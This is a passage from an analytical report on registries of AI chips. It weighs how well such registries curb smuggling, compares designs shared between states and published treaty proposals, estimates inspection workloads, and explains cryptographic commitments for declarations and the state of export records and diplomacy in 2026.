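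A registry can still reduce smuggling and make it more expensive, even if it can't end it. The Florida defendants allegedly got 400 chips through before investigators stopped their next exports. Company-1 may have moved a hundred times as many. Smuggling 450,000 chips would take about eight front companies the size of Company-1, or 1,125 that each moved 400. Smugglers would have to set up each one, find it a supplier and trust its owner to keep quiet.

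To get that benefit, the registry would have to act quickly. A check every six months would have come far too late for a scheme that allegedly moved $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks. Officials could instead hold a new buyer's second delivery until the chips in the first had signed from the declared site. The cost to an honest buyer can be estimated. If the check delayed $30 million worth of servers by ten days and the buyer paid 10 per cent interest, it would lose:

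$30 million × 10% × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ $82,000

That is about 0.3 per cent of the purchase price, plus any business the buyer lost while waiting. The delay would be a real nuisance for a new cloud company, though established buyers could avoid it.

Honest owners also suffer when governments cannot tell them apart from smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the November rule requires licences for shipments of high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. An honest Malaysian company with 500 GPUs has no official record to prove that they are all where it says they are. A registry might burden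 such a company less than the present rules do.

The reply is therefore convincing for smuggling by private companies, as long as officials act on the alerts. It is much weaker for rented computing power, because the registry would impose costs on the data centre and still not identify the user. It is weakest against a government that wants the chips for its own use. Such a government does not need to make a profit, so it may pay the higher cost, and it can order its companies to confirm whatever entries it likes.

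## Registries shared between states

A government can falsify its own registry, so a purely national registry proves little to other countries. States that want to rely on one another's records have to agree on who keeps them and who may check them. The table compares three arrangements.

| | One central registry | Linked national registries | Supplier-run scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters data | Chipmakers and owners, usually through their governments | Each country's companies, in their own national registry | Sellers at export, then foreign buyers as a condition of sale |
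| Who reads it | An international body, and member states as far as the treaty allows | Each government reads its own entries and can ask another about a particular chip | The exporting states |
| Who inspects | International inspectors | National inspectors, perhaps with foreign observers | Inspectors from the exporting states, or auditors they approve |
| What happens on a breach | The body reports it and member states impose penalties | The country where the chip is applies its own law | The exporting states stop sales, repairs and updates |

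Suppose an American company sells a chip to a data centre in Norway. A central registry would change the owner and location in a single entry. Under linked registries, the American registry would mark the chip as exported and the Norwegian registry would open a new entry under the same identifier. In a supplier-run scheme, the United States would keep the entry and the Norwegian buyer would report to the United States.

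Linking national registries requires the least new authority. European countries already search one another's vehicle registries through a system called EUCARIS, which helps them trace stolen cars. To link chip registries, states would have to agree on a format for identifiers and on whether to count dies or packages. If a chip were exported from the United States to Norway, and the American registry closed its entry but Norway never opened one, the chip would disappear from both totals. The American registry should therefore keep its entry open until Norway confirms the new one. Linking offers no protection against a state that falsifies its own registry.

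A supplier-run scheme can punish a buyer quickly, but only if the buyer wants more chips. Buyers also learn nothing from it about the chips the exporting states keep at home. Only a central registry would let the United States and China check each other, and they would first have to create a body that both trust.

### The published designs

Three proposals describe parts of these arrangements, and all rely on companies to supply the data. Sastry and colleagues suggest that makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors would search for diversion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have owners and data-centre operators register their chips with a central regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes two records, one of what each factory makes and sells, and another of each finished chip's serial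 number, owners, transfers and declared purpose.

The proposals differ more over who would be in charge. Sastry and colleagues name no institution, and they disagree about which of their paper's ideas are desirable. They want answers about privacy and misuse by oppressive governments before anyone builds a registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an international body that would set standards and issue warnings but might have no power over states. National governments would seize undeclared chips, and suppliers would cut off firmware updates or design software. The paper also considers a regime run by the main chip-producing countries, which would be closer to the supplier-run scheme.

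The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and submit a register. Three ordinary eight-GPU servers in one building would count. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before transferring any AI chip. A broken chip would count as working until international officials certified its destruction.

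These rules close many of the gaps in other proposals, including false retirement, but they would create a great deal of work. If 5 per cent of 15 million chips failed each year and each one went to a repairer:

15,000,000 × 5% = 750,000 transfers a year, or about 2,050 a day

The treaty's technical body would have to approve all of these as well as every sale. In practice, it would have to approve routine repairs in batches.

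Under MIRI's draft, a council that initially consists of the United States and China approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another state finds suspicious. The council decides by consensus. If that rule applies to challenge inspections, either country could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model for these inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A chip treaty with a two-member council would need a similar default for its challenge inspections to be of much use.

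The penalties include sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disable a violator's data centres. According to the draft's notes, gathering chips in declared sites would make disabling them easier. A state that filed an honest register would therefore be telling its rivals which sites to target.

The resemblance between these designs is weaker evidence than it appears. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* took most of its mechanisms from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both *Mechanisms to Verify* and the draft treaty. None of the four works out a system of linked national registries in detail.

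### Could states build one within a year?

The one-year estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes worldwide political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper calls its assumptions "very optimistic" and describes most of its estimates as low-confidence. It gives separate, often longer estimates for the measures that would make a registry's entries hard to fake.

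| Measure | Estimated time to design and introduce |
|---|---|
| Ownership and location registry | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Chip identities that a hostile state could not forge | 1 to 3 years |
| Packaging that shows whether somebody has tampered with a chip | 1 to 5 years |
| Location checks by timed messages | 2 to 4 years |

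Inspecting the sites could also take more than a year. The paper suggests that a threshold of one megawatt would cover thousands to tens of thousands of data centres, although many of them contain no AI chips. Suppose that 280 inspectors, as many as the IAEA had in 2021, work in pairs and each pair finishes one site a week:

5,000 sites ÷ 140 pairs ≈ 36 weeks

20,000 sites ÷ 140 pairs ≈ 143 weeks

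The lower figure fits within a year only if the inspectors are already trained and every country has agreed to admit them. Countries would first have to negotiate and ratify an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I nuclear treaty in 1991, but it did not take effect until 1994.

A year is a reasonable estimate for setting up a database that owners fill in themselves, especially within one country or among close allies. A registry that the United States and China could use to check each other would probably take several years. MIRI's 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even with full cooperation, because MIRI accepts in its notes that states might first have to build more data-centre space for the chips they gather.

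### The first declaration

Every shared registry has to start with a list of the chips each state already has. Rivals can check that the listed chips exist, but not that the list is complete.

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with incomplete declarations before. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several, so there was probably more plutonium. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, but its new authorities revealed a further stock in 2011, after the government fell. A chip carries no chemical evidence of how many others were delivered with it, so rival states would have to rely on chipmakers' production and delivery records.

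Those records are least useful for smuggled chips. If China held 1.6 million smuggled H100 equivalents, the top of Epoch AI's range, and declared only the median of 660,000, its declaration would match the best outside estimate exactly:

1,600,000 − 660,000 = 940,000 H100 equivalents undeclared

That is 94 times the number of chips in the smaller of Barnett's training runs. If China had only 290,000 chips, the bottom of the range, an honest declaration would look suspicious.

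China would also have to admit to holding illegally exported chips, and each serial number it declared could help American prosecutors find the people who supplied the chip. China would probably insist on a promise that nobody would use the declaration in court. The United States would find that promise hard to make with smuggling trials pending.

China would have similar doubts about an American declaration. Sales records would not cover Google's own chips, and military sites might be closed to inspectors. Large sites are the easiest to find by other means. In its draft, MIRI describes clusters of more than 100,000 H100 equivalents as hard to hide and says intelligence services can probably find those of about 10,000. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects those below 100 to be difficult to find.

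A state could therefore divide 10,000 undeclared chips among more than a hundred small buildings. This would make training slower and more awkward, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better distributed training methods may let separate sites work as a single cluster.

States could allow corrections to their declarations without penalty for a fixed period, since an honest government might well overlook a warehouse of chips. Interviews with data-centre technicians and rewards for whistleblowers could reveal some deliberate omissions. These measures would not make a rival certain that every chip had been declared, so a treaty would have to remain useful even if each side had some undeclared chips.

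### Sharing records without exposing sites

A state might declare its chips more readily if it did not have to reveal where they all were. It could instead share a fingerprint of its declaration, a short string computed from the text by a cryptographic hash function. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint or to find two texts that share one. In 2019 researchers at Princeton proposed a similar scheme for declaring nuclear sites.

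The state writes an entry for each chip and adds a long random number to each entry. Without that number, a rival could compute fingerprints for every likely combination of chip and site and look for matches. The state then publishes a fingerprint of each entry and keeps everything else secret. The fingerprints and random numbers below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Secret text | Secret random number | Published fingerprint |
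|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip 0417, Site A | 58213… | 9e41… |
| 2 | Chip 0418, Site A | 90467… | 27bc… |
| 3 | Chip 0419, Site B | 11735… | f08a… |
| 4 | Chip 0420, Site C | 64982… | 5d16… |

Three months later, inspectors draw entry 3 at random. The state reveals "Chip 0419, Site B" and the random number. The inspectors compute the fingerprint, get f08a…, and visit Site B to check the chip. They learn nothing about Sites A and C.

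Suppose the state has secretly sold chip 0419 and wants to show the inspectors chip 0420 at Site C instead. It cannot rewrite entry 3, because the new text would not produce f08a…. It has to either open the original entry, which leads to an empty slot, or refuse, which would be suspicious.

The method does not show that the list is complete. If the state also has chip 0421 at Site D but never wrote an entry for it, the inspectors could open all four entries, find all four chips and still not learn about the fifth.

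Makers' records might reveal a missing chip. If they show that five chips reached the country but there are only four fingerprints, one chip has been left out. But the state could hide the omission by listing chip 0418 twice. The two entries would have different random numbers, so their fingerprints would look unrelated, and inspectors would notice the duplicate only if they happened to open both.

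A state with a million chips would not have to publish a million fingerprints. It could combine them in pairs until only one was left, a structure called a Merkle tree. If F1 to F4 are the four fingerprints in the table:

F12 = fingerprint of F1 and F2 together

F34 = fingerprint of F3 and F4 together

Root = fingerprint of F12 and F34 together

The state publishes only the root. To open entry 3, it reveals the entry, its random number, and the fingerprints F4 and F12. The inspectors compute F3, then F34, then the root, and compare the result with the published root. With 2^20 (about a million) entries, each opening needs only 20 extra fingerprints. The root doesn't show how many chips there are, so the state would have to declare the total separately before anyone could compare it with outside records.

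Each opened entry reveals a site, so this secrecy decreases with every check. After a few years of random checks, the inspectors would know nearly all the large sites. That may be acceptable, since large sites are hard to hide. For a sensitive site, the state could bring the chosen server to a neutral building for inspection.

Fingerprints would be especially useful for the first declaration. If the United States and China published the fingerprints of their lists on the same day, neither could adjust its list after seeing the other's.

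### What other countries record

Several countries outside the United States already collect information that a shared registry could use, mostly when chips cross a border. Malaysia's rule is the most specific. Since July 2025, its trade ministry has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

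The rule therefore gives Malaysia a record of lawful chip exports, but not of who owns the chips still in the country. This may be why the trade minister had to ask Nvidia for the names of its Malaysian customers after the rack in Shanghai became known.

Taiwan's records could be more useful, because so many chips and servers are first shipped from there. Taiwan requires permits to export goods on its list of strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need approval to supply.

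Singapore also requires permits for strategic goods, but its government has said that it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Sales figures are a poor guide to how many chips are there. In the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent, according to the company's annual report. A registry based on billing addresses would have overstated Singapore's share by a factor of at least nine.

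In the Gulf, the known reporting duties come from the supplier, the United States. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. This is a small supplier-run scheme, although it covers two companies rather than whole countries.

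China has plans for something closer to a national inventory, though its purpose is to help customers find spare computing capacity. In May 2025 its industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing centres. The plan called for common identifiers for computing resources by 2026. The identifiers would describe services for sale, which need not correspond to individual chips, and foreign inspectors would have no access to them.

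If Taiwan and Malaysia used the same chip identifiers, officials could match the two countries' export permits and see which chips had passed through both. Officials would still miss smuggled chips and sales within each country.

### The San Francisco Declaration and the US–China talks

Two diplomatic efforts in late 2026 might have produced a commitment to share such records, but neither did so publicly. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on protecting AI supply chains. The full text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, does not mention a registry, chip tracking or inspections. It reaffirms cooperation on enforcing each country's own policies, promises working groups and proposes five. The groups on supply-chain cooperation and security hubs could each take up common identifiers later.

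The membership would suit a supplier-run scheme fairly well. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories include Japan and South Korea, which are important to chip production, and Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which buy or trade chips. Taiwan and Malaysia did not sign. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines, was expected to join later, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

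Talks between the United States and China have dealt with other subjects. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The governments also discussed a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but VOA reports that it was not yet operating in mid-November.

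President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives the American treasury secretary's account of the main result, an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that China promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions declaring or counting chips. A private commitment is possible but seems unlikely while the two countries are still arguing over chip exports.

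### Who would accept a shared registry

China has little reason to join a supplier-run scheme. It would have to report to the United States in return for chips it is trying to replace. According to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, it has ordered few of the H200s it could buy under licence. China's foreign ministry also opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA.

A central registry would offer China more. China would learn how many chips the United States has, and under MIRI's draft it would have equal power on the council. If the registry supported a limit on training, the limit would also hold back the United States, and the draft lists the loss of the American lead among the costs. But China would have to reveal its smuggled chips and Huawei's true output, and it might suspect that the United States would use those figures to design better export controls.

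For the United States, the attractions are almost reversed. A supplier-run scheme extends its existing export controls and requires no disclosure of chips at home. A central registry would bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and its files would be an obvious target for spies. Sastry and colleagues warn of the same espionage risk for a regulator that collects reports on how companies use their chips.

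The best American argument for a central registry is that export controls do not reveal how many chips China makes for itself. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created dangerous pressure to build more American ones. Reliable chip counts might prevent a similar mistake, though the paper accepts that openness can sometimes intensify a race.

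States that only buy chips have less say. They might accept a supplier-run scheme if a clean inventory meant faster deliveries or no separate licence for each shipment. Linked registries would suit these states better, because each would keep its own data and decide who could inspect. Under MIRI's draft, they would have to declare their chips to a body overseen by the United States and China, which could admit them to its council or leave them out.

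If the exporting states ran the registry, buyer countries would worry mainly that those states could change the conditions after the buyers had built their data centres. A worried country might register its American chips and also buy some from Huawei. The registry would then record only part of that country's stock, and the share it missed would grow as Chinese chips improved.
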